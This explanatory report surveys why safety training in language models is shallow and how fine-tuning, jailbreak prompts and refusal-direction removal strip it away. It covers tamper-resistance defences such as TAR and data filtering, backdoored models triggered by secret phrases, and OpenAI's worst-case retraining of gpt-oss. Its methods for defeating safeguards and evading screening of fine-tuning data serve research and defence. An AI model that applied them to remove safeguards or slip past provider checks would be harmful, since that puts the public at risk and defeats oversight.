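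Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of tasks that a model can't perform, and found a different direction for each. But strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

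Describing refusal as "a single direction" is therefore too simple, but removing one direction is often enough to stop a model from refusing.

### A pull back to the original training

Pre-training uses far more data than post-training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that, because of this, later training on a small dataset tends to move a model back towards what it learned in pre-training. They call this tendency elasticity.

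They compare datasets to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, the stiffest spring stretches least. In the comparison, a bigger dataset is a stiffer spring, and the pull is further fine-tuning:

$$|D_i|\times\Delta_i\approx\text{constant}$$

$|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset, and $\Delta_i$ is how much worse the model's predictions of that dataset become. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, a little fine-tuning should worsen the model's predictions of the safety data roughly 1,000 times as much as its predictions of the pre-training data. This would explain why models stop refusing requests but keep their general knowledge.

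The derivation treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. A model of limited size has to favour the patterns that are most common in its data overall. But the theorem assumes the model is trained on all the datasets combined, whereas developers train on one after another, so the most recent data could have more influence than its size suggests. The theorem also assumes that a few patterns make up most of each dataset, following a specific mathematical form, an assumption that Ji and colleagues consider its main theoretical weakness.

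Their experiments used models with up to 13 billion weights. In one, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Going backwards was easier in every comparison, as measured by the training loss, though with safety data the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The later versions' answers may also have been harder to predict, which could explain the difference.

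In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but became unsafe faster and ended up less safe than the others. Safety also fell faster at first in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

This result fits the picture of a stretched spring snapping back, but it is hard to reconcile with the formula. If larger datasets are stiffer, training on 10,000 safe examples should be harder to undo than training on 1,000, but it was easier. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the experiment measured the safety of the models' answers and the formula concerns their predictions of the data. Still, the experiment doesn't confirm the claimed relation to dataset size. The effect of model size may not be general either, since Li, Liu and colleagues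 found no consistent link between a model's size and how easily fine-tuning attacks work.

Ordinary forgetting is a simpler possible explanation. When a neural network learns a new task, it often gets worse at an old one because both depend on the same weights. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of safety to this kind of forgetting. Alssum and colleagues adapted methods that help networks remember old tasks, including one that keeps showing the model stored safety examples, and these reduced the loss of safety in three families of models. That supports their view but doesn't rule out elasticity, because repeating safety examples also effectively enlarges the safety dataset. They add that harmful training data, besides causing forgetting, directly contradicts what the model learned before.

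### Seven sentences

A jailbreak works without any change to the weights, so forgetting can't explain why it works. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour that a model still has some probability of showing.

They treat the model as a mixture of a good mode and a bad mode, each of which writes text in its own way. Before the model reads anything, the bad mode has a small share of the probability, $\alpha$. Each sentence in the prompt then changes the odds, depending on how much more likely the bad mode would have been to write it. If every sentence is $r$ times as likely under the bad mode, the odds after $n$ sentences are:

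$$\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times r^n$$

Suppose the bad mode starts with a probability of one in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999, and each sentence is three times as likely under the bad mode as otherwise. Seven sentences multiply the odds by 3⁷, or 2,187, which makes them 2,187 to 999. The probability of the bad mode is then 2,187 / 3,186, or about 69%. After ten sentences it is 98%.

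Better safety training makes the attack longer but doesn't prevent it. If the bad mode started at one in a million, 13 sentences would bring it to 61%. Making it 1,000 times rarer has therefore cost the attacker only about six more sentences. The theorem gives a length that is always sufficient:

$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

$\beta$ is the average strength of the evidence in each sentence. In the example, it is log 3, or about 1.1. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is how close the model's average score must come to that of the bad mode. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the example needs ten sentences.

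The proof assumes that the model behaves like a mixture of this kind and that the bad mode's share is above zero. It also assumes that the bad mode stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the two modes remain different enough for each new sentence to add evidence. Finally, the user must be able to enter a long enough prompt, and Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model.

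OpenAI's discovery of a "toxic persona" feature is some evidence that models contain something like a bad mode, but nobody can extract that mode and measure its share. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable and used its text to prompt the ordinary chat model. The chat model became disagreeable after about three sentences, or about four with its standard system prompt. This supports the mechanism, but it is far easier to imagine prompting a chatbot to be disagreeable than prompting it to give reliable help with a weapon.

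An attacker needs more text in a conversation than in a single prompt, because the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good mode. Generating many answers and choosing the best-behaved one also gives only a little protection. If the system chooses from 1,000 answers, the attacker in the example needs just over six extra sentences. This method always delivers one of the answers, even if all of them are bad.

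The theorem describes what the model is likely to write, so it doesn't cover a separate safety classifier, which can block any answer before the user sees it. The classifier also has its own weights, so a prompt that shifts the model's output needn't affect the classifier's decision, and a long run of bad sentences may be easy for it to detect. Classifiers can still fail. The UK AI Security Institute got past those around GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, though it had to find cases they got wrong.

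### Do the explanations compete?

The opening-words and direction accounts mostly describe the same event at different levels. A chat model's activations at the end of the prompt determine the first word of its answer, and Arditi and colleagues looked for their direction in those activations. They also found that a jailbreak string reduced the signal along that direction to about the level seen with a harmless request, though they tested only one string on one small model.

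| Explanation | What it predicts well | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training changes mainly the first few words | A few adjustments to the weights remove refusals, and supplying a harmful opening gets past them | Harmful fine-tuning still works after deeper safety training |
| Refusal depends on one or a few directions | Training on one kind of harmful request unlocks others, and general abilities survive | A system prompt can restore many refusals after the direction is gone |
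| Later training pulls a model back towards its original training | A small dataset can undo the effect of a much larger one | Larger models aren't consistently easier to alter |
| The model is a mixture of good and bad modes | Long prompts can draw out behaviour that training has made rare | The theorem doesn't cover changes to the weights |

The refusal direction best explains why the damage spreads so widely. When Microsoft trained gpt-oss-20b on one prompt about fake news, the model began to comply with many other kinds of harmful request. If different refusals share a mechanism, weakening it for one request weakens it for the rest. This could also explain why training on English examples removed refusals in Chinese and French.

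Other results need more than one explanation. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a model to answer harmless requests that contained alarming words. It then complied with harmful requests much more often if those words had been scattered through the training text than if they had always come at the end. In both cases the model had learned to open with an answer instead of a refusal, so a change in its first few words can't explain the difference, and what it learned to ignore in the request must matter too.

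Emergent misalignment is also hard to explain as a loss of refusals or a return to pre-training. A model that suggests a bank robbery to someone short of money is behaving in a new way, and a base model wouldn't normally respond like that. The idea of a bad mode fits better, especially since a little training on good examples can reverse the change.

### Do they hold for models that reason first?

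Most of this evidence comes from chat models that answer immediately. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and could decide to refuse at any point in it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open-weight models of this kind on 1,946 requests. Each model reasoned about every request five times and generated five answers from each piece of reasoning. Answers that shared the same reasoning were much more alike than answers to the same request in general, so the reasoning influences whether the model refuses.

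In one model, the shallowness seems to be in the reasoning rather than the answer. The model was a Llama with 8 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. For requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered, the first sentence of its reasoning often determined which it did. It always refused one request about identity theft when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking for this, but nearly always complied when the reasoning began by treating the question as the model's own puzzle. Another model trained to imitate R1 reacted to these openings in much the same way.

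OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached its decision more gradually than DeepSeek's two models. OpenAI had trained it to reason about safety rules, while DeepSeek's models had learned by copying another model's reasoning. That may explain the difference, but the models also differ in size, and Yamaguchi and colleagues can't separate the effects of training and size.

Refusal can also weaken at the end of a model's reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used activations to predict, at each point in the reasoning, whether a model would refuse. In several models with incomplete safety training, the predicted likelihood of refusal dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. These models seem to detect that they should refuse but then fail to do so, much as chat models can detect harm partway through a harmful answer.

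Removing a refusal direction made all four of Yamaguchi and colleagues' reasoning models more willing to comply, but it worked less reliably than in chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems to be more closely tied to the ability to reason in these models. The theorem might apply to them in a weaker form, because reasoning about safety rules would count as evidence for the good mode, as polite replies do in a conversation. Nobody has tested this, and Ji and colleagues' experiments didn't include reasoning models.

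Fine-tuning can remove a reasoning model's refusals without doing much harm to its abilities. Microsoft showed this with gpt-oss-20b, whose refusals were easy to train away even though they were hard to remove by cutting out a single direction in its activations.

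## Can a model be made to resist harmful retraining?

Nobody has yet found a way to stop someone who can retrain a model freely from removing its refusals. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training works better, though the best evidence comes from small models and one area of biology. Companies that host fine-tuning have an easier job than those that release weights, because they can test and repair a customer's model before anyone uses it.

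To protect an open-weight model, a developer can try to train refusals that survive retraining, even though the model still contains the knowledge needed to help with a weapon. Another approach is to keep the relevant science out of the model, so that it has little to offer even if it complies with a harmful request. There is good reason to expect this second protection to last longer, because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily only when the knowledge behind them is already there.

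### Rehearsing the attack

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is a prominent attempt at a lasting safeguard. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks during training and adjusted the model so that the attacks would fail.

The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as training to refuse or training that suppresses what the model knows about a dangerous subject. TAR then repeats a cycle, 750 times in the main experiments. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, as an attacker would, adjusting the copy's weights in 64 steps. It then measures how unsafe the copy has become, estimates which change to the original weights would have made the attack less effective, and makes a small change of that kind. The simulated attacks vary so that the model doesn't learn to resist only one.

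It isn't practical to trace exactly how a change to the original weights carries through all 64 steps, so TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

A model that writes nonsense is safe, so this process could succeed by ruining the model. To prevent that, TAR minimises a sum of two losses:

$$\lambda_1\,L_{\text{attacked}}+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

$L_{\text{attacked}}$ measures how unsafe the copies are after the attacks. $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ measures how badly the defended model predicts ordinary text, and how far its internal activity on that text has shifted from its starting point. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each loss counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues gave the first loss four times the weight of the second.

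They also had to decide what counts as unsafe. The obvious choice was to make the attacked copy as bad as possible at predicting harmful text. But the model then learned to make the attacker's loss shoot up for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered and succeeded. So they rewarded uncertainty instead, measured as entropy:

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability the copy gives to the next word $v$. If it gives four possible words 25% each, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. High entropy on a dangerous subject means the attacked copy is guessing. With this measure, the simulated attacks eventually failed from beginning to end.

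The researchers tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. They attacked the defended model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of which ran for 500 steps.

| Subject | Correct answers without TAR | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
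|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the attacks recovered little. After the same attacks, models with four other defences answered between 61% and 66% of the biology questions correctly. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which few companies would accept in a product.

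TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time on the model with TAR and 72.5% on the one with ordinary safety training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Why did the claims shrink?

Other researchers soon found that these defences were weaker than their makers had reported. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise, and its makers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

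Qi and colleagues repeated that test with the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the order of the training examples. The original code had switched shuffling off, so every run of the attack was identical. Across five random orders, shuffling alone was enough to make the defence fail. Shuffling could also defeat TAR. The results changed again when the researchers ran the same fine-tuning with another program, slightly altered how the size of the adjustments rose and fell during training, or changed the format of the test prompts.

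None of these attacks is clever, but they matter because a developer tests a limited number of attacks and an attacker is free to try others. A defence developed by training against simulated attacks may protect mainly against the ones used in training. Tamirisa and colleagues had already seen signs of this in TAR, which was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on, as LoRA does, and against some sizes of adjustment not used in its training.

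Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating a safe. One common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, but does not cover other tools or longer attempts. They want claims about models to be similarly narrow. TAR's developers first claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version of their paper, which cites the re-test, claims hundreds of steps.

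A low score on a multiple-choice test can also mislead developers into thinking a model has unlearned a subject. Qi and colleagues found that models which had supposedly unlearned a subject often kept the information in a form that was easy to recover.

### Twenty-one models, nine attacks

Each team chose its own attacks and measures, so nobody could tell which defence was best. A review by Casper and colleagues had found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of retraining, while outside testers found that the best defences resisted only several hundred. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Llama 3 with added defences.

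The researchers used nine attacks. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to imitate a business that weakens safeguards by accident. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data in different ways, including in other languages. The ninth altered the model's internal activity as it ran, without changing its weights. For each pair of model and attack, a program ran 40 trials to search for the most damaging settings, for a total of 7,560 trials.

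The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, the search could pick a model that agrees to every request but can no longer carry them out. When the researchers dropped the rule, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

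Every model failed, with a worst score above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90. A form of jailbreak-tuning, the method FAR.AI had used on hosted models, was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was almost as effective. The attack that did not change the weights had comparatively little effect on the larger models. Training on harmless data also raised the scores, to an average of 0.35 for the ordinary Llama 3 chat model.

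A model can have a high final score even if the attack did little. The Mistral chat model scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it, so its safeguards were already weak.

The companies' post-training made no consistent difference. Qwen's chat models ended up slightly less harmful than their base models, while Llama's ended up slightly more harmful. When the researchers read the Llama answers, the chat models seemed to refuse about as often as the base models but to write better answers when they complied. Training that makes a model more helpful can therefore also make it more useful to an attacker.

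Larger models were no better at resisting the attack. In a smaller set of tests, with 30 trials and 64 harmful examples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models had scored 0.81 and 0.83 after the same kind of attack.

### How the defences did

TAR had the largest effect of the five published defences, but it also reduced the model's general performance the most. It lowered the Llama model's worst score by 0.12, to about 0.76. Before any attack, the defended model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Some of this drop occurred because the model often wrote out its answer instead of giving the required letter. When another model marked the answers by their meaning, the score rose to 24%, still far below the undefended model's.

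Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, to three models with 8 billion weights. Four of the seven barely changed the average harmfulness score after attacks on the two post-trained models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and attackers could still get average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. The CTRL result may be partly due to the training settings or data, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage.

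Booster, a method that looks for weights that harmful training data changes less, did well against a weaker attack. Only 2% of the examples in that attack were harmful, and training stopped after at most 64 steps. Once the researchers had tuned Booster's settings, it reduced the harmfulness score of an attacked Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama base model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, models protected by any version of Booster or TAR they tried scored at least 0.82.

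Booster offers little protection against someone who has downloaded a model, because they have no reason to stop after 64 steps or to dilute the harmful data. It could be more useful to a company that hosts fine-tuning, because the company can limit the length of training and screen out most of the harmful examples.

TamperBench's main tests stop at models with 8 billion weights, and its scores depend on the choice of grader. When a second automatic grader marked the same answers, the published TAR model's average score after harmful attacks was 0.41, against 0.76 for the undefended model. This gap is much bigger than in the main results, although TAR's damage to the model may explain part of it, since muddled answers get low marks. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) warns of disinformation campaigns and instructions for hazardous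 chemicals, but TamperBench measured neither. It also tested only defences that rely on refusal.

Newer defences, like TAR, train the model against simulated attacks, but they make those attacks stronger. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a longer attack and saves computing by reusing the resulting change in the weights for several rounds of defence. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, harmful fine-tuning succeeded on 18.2% of requests in one test, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. When the attacker used a different set of harmful examples, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%, so most of the advantage disappeared. The TAR model did worse than the one with ordinary safety training in both cases, at 91.2% and 97.0%. The PATCHER results come from its developers, and TAR's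 history is a good reason to wait for independent tests.

An open-weight model's safeguards can also be defeated without retraining. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simpler techniques that need no fine-tuning also worked against models defended with TAR or a similar method. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to retraining is an incomplete standard for models people run on their own machines.

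### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defences add something to a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the model from learning it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data.

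The researchers had another model extract a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pre-training documents. Many of these must have been harmless, since an ordinary medical paper can mention two of the terms. In the last phase of training, a gentler version therefore passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that separated worrying biology from ordinary biology. This cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

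To test the models, O'Brien and colleagues started with the same kind of multiple-choice biology questions that Tamirisa and colleagues had used. Many were easy to guess. Someone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% right. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test, in which a model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. Filtering didn't lower their scores for general knowledge and common sense.

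The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the worrying biology documents for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with the best defences added after training. In earlier work, researchers had consistently undone such defences within several hundred steps.

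Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either. The researchers trained the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a business might train on its own documents, and their biology scores didn't change. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it meets harmful material. This is an important advantage of filtering, because many people weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to.

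These results fit the idea that later training pulls a model back towards what it learned first. A model trained on filtered data learned much less about the dangerous subject to begin with, so an attacker has to teach it that subject instead of just restoring access to what it already knows.

Even so, 10,000 steps is a modest barrier. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The documents and questions used in these tests, along with similar sets on other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. Nobody knows how much of this material an attacker would need.

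The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology by having Claude rewrite the worrying documents with errors and adding the results to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The rewritten text may have taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

### What happens when someone supplies the missing facts?

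A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. To test how much this weakens the defence, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the supplied text. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract, none of the defences worked, alone or combined.

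How serious this is depends on what the person still lacks after finding the right paper. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model probably adds little in such cases, because anyone with a search tool could look up the same text. That is fair for their test, which only required an answer found in a single abstract. A more capable model could combine many papers and explain where an experiment had gone wrong, which this kind of test wouldn't measure.

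Filtering also works for only some kinds of harm. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference depends on how precise the knowledge is. The facts someone needs for a weapon are specific and appear in a small share of documents. A model can learn to be rude or agree to a bad request from almost any text, because neither takes special knowledge. If they are right, a developer could use filtering to keep a model ignorant of virology but would need another method to stop it from insulting people.

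The experiments tested only factual knowledge, in small models that had never been trained as chatbots. They don't show that filtering would work equally well on a frontier model, which might infer some of the missing facts.

### Moonshot trims a model's hacking skills

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities amid growing fears about AI-powered attacks. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

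The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%. The new model gained 48 percentage points over that score, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal. Moonshot therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the model it released is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Knowledge of biology may be easier to remove from a model than the ability to attack software. A model that can write complex software and find the faults in it already has much of what an attack requires, and nobody would buy a coding model without those skills.

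The removal may also be easier to undo if it happened late in training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes from Moonshot's announcement that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, Moonshot left material out of a later stage of training, and whatever the base model had learned about attacks is still in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* gives little reason to expect that kind of removal to survive retraining, because the models it tested had never seen most of the missing material.

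Outsiders could not check any of this at the launch, as Maier noted, because Moonshot had only promised to release the weights by 4 November. The company released them that day, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). A month later, nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost skill. This would be fairly simple to measure, with 81% as the starting point and 90.5% as a natural target.

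### Screening, testing and repair by a provider

A company that hosts fine-tuning keeps control of the weights, so it doesn't need a model that resists every attack. It can screen the customer's data before training, test the finished model, and repair it if necessary.

Screening training data stops careless attackers and honest mistakes, but checks that judge each example on its own can be evaded, as *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed on OpenAI's service. A provider therefore also has to examine the finished model. This works well for catching damage from harmless data, because a customer who doesn't know about the damage won't have tried to hide it. It is less reliable against someone who has trained the model to misbehave only after a secret phrase, as researchers did with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

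Repair could get around this difficulty, because a provider can repair every model without knowing which ones are bad. Whether this is practical depends on how much it costs and whether the customer's model still does its job afterwards. Zhang, He and colleagues reported in *Safety at One Shot* (January 2026) that training an altered model ten times on a single example was enough to repair it. The example was a general request for help in getting past security, answered with a short refusal.

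They compared this with other methods on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, which they had fine-tuned to write database queries. This harmless training had raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 15.4%.

| Method | Harmful answers | Score on the customer's task | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Antidote, which removes weights linked to harm | 10.8% | 92.5 | About 2 minutes |
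| BackdoorAlign, which trains on safety examples with a hidden trigger | 6.9% | 91.5 | About 13 minutes |
| DirectionAlign, which resets some of the weights | 2.1% | 96.8 | About 80 minutes |
| STAR-DSS, which steers training word by word | 0.0% | 99.0 | About 147 minutes |
| A single refusal example | 0.0% | 99.4 | About 1 minute |

The repair also worked on models that someone had deliberately altered. After training on 100 harmful examples, a Llama 3 model gave harmful answers to 95.5% of requests, and the repair reduced this to zero. It had the same effect on a version trained to misbehave after a secret trigger, and the provider didn't need to know the trigger. The repair still worked when the number of harmful examples was increased to 1,000.

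Zhang and colleagues explain this by looking at how a refusal example changes the weights. Each example produces many adjustments, but the top 20 directions account for between 86% and 95% of their strength. Different general refusals produce much the same adjustments, which are almost the opposite of those produced by harmful examples. One refusal example can therefore have most of the effect of hundreds. The same property makes refusals easy to remove, since a handful of examples can also push the model back.

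However, the researchers used a program to choose their single example from 256 candidates, and the choice mattered. On a badly corrupted Llama 2 model, general refusals cut harmful answers from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware left them at 16.4%. GPT-4.1 needed ten examples because OpenAI's service doesn't accept fewer. Repair also can't make a model much safer than its original training allows. A Mistral model still gave harmful answers to 16.4% of requests after repair, compared with 23.6% before anyone had altered it.

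A repaired model might also refuse too much. The tests of usefulness covered database queries, mathematics, summaries, general knowledge and conversation, so they don't directly show whether the model now refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Tiny Aya showed this side effect when Nikkumbh and colleagues added refusals to its training data. Adding more safety examples than necessary also made the models worse at the customer's task, so a provider can't simply use a large number to be sure.

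The repair lasts only while the provider controls the weights. A customer who wants the harmful version back has to buy another round of fine-tuning, and the provider can then repair that model too or close the account. The provider can also put safety classifiers around the repaired model to block harmful answers the repair didn't prevent. But anyone with a downloaded copy can undo the repair in minutes.

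## How much harm can an altered model do?

An altered model may attempt anything a user asks, but its abilities limit the harm it can do. In August 2025, OpenAI retrained one of its own models to help with biological threats and hacking, and judged that the altered model did not reach the company's threshold for serious danger. Open-weight models have become much more capable since then, and people have shared thousands of altered ones. The clearest harm so far is sexual abuse imagery. Criminals also trade altered language models, but little public evidence links those models to particular attacks.

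### Willingness, ability and uplift

Retraining can change which requests a model refuses, how well it can carry them out, or both. Removing refusals gives users access to abilities the model already has, while further training on a subject such as hacking may add to those abilities.

Removing refusals can also make a model less capable. Fine-tuning barely lowered GPT-4's test scores, but removing a refusal direction from reasoning models reduced their ability more. An attacker can try several methods and keep the version that works best.

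Uplift is what a person can do with the altered model beyond what other tools already allow. It depends on the person's skill. A model that writes malware may only save an experienced hacker time, but it may give a beginner something they couldn't have written. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a new one provides almost no uplift, even if both are dangerous.

Nobody can ethically test uplift by asking volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers usually grade a model's written answers instead. These grades can be badly wrong. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) examined a common method that counts how many expected technical terms appear in an answer about chemical weapons. The method detected only 10.5% of the realistic mistakes that the researchers put into good answers, though a single such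 mistake can make a whole procedure useless.

The paper's own method has another model compare each part of an answer with reference answers. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was more useful, compared with 75% for counting terms and 72% for simply choosing the longer answer. But it caught only 50.9% of the mistakes, so a high score for a dangerous answer is weak evidence that someone could use it.

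### OpenAI attacks its own model

Companies that released open-weight models used to report how often the released version refused harmful requests. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

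They compared the results with OpenAI's "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful extra help ("uplift") that enables them to create known biological threats.

The researchers first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including exercises in finding errors in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or cracks a code.

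The biology training had a large effect on some tests. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. But it fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

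They also compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the High threshold. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat a version of o3 without refusals by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with a browser.

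Retraining did much less for hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so training it not to refuse couldn't reveal any hidden ability. The extra training raised its score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Practice at hacking puzzles didn't fix gpt-oss's general weaknesses in managing its time, using its tools and sticking with promising ideas.

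Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so the company expected the release to add little to what people could already download.

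OpenAI was judging its own product, but the test was much more demanding than counting refusals. The test's main weakness is that a real attacker might have had better data or tools. If anything, the comparison with other open models was biased against gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same dangerous training.

One result complicates the case for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's pre-training data, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model without that reduction. Half of the material may be enough to learn from, so this result doesn't contradict the stronger results O'Brien and colleagues got when they filtered out nearly all such material.

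### Open-weight models by December 2026

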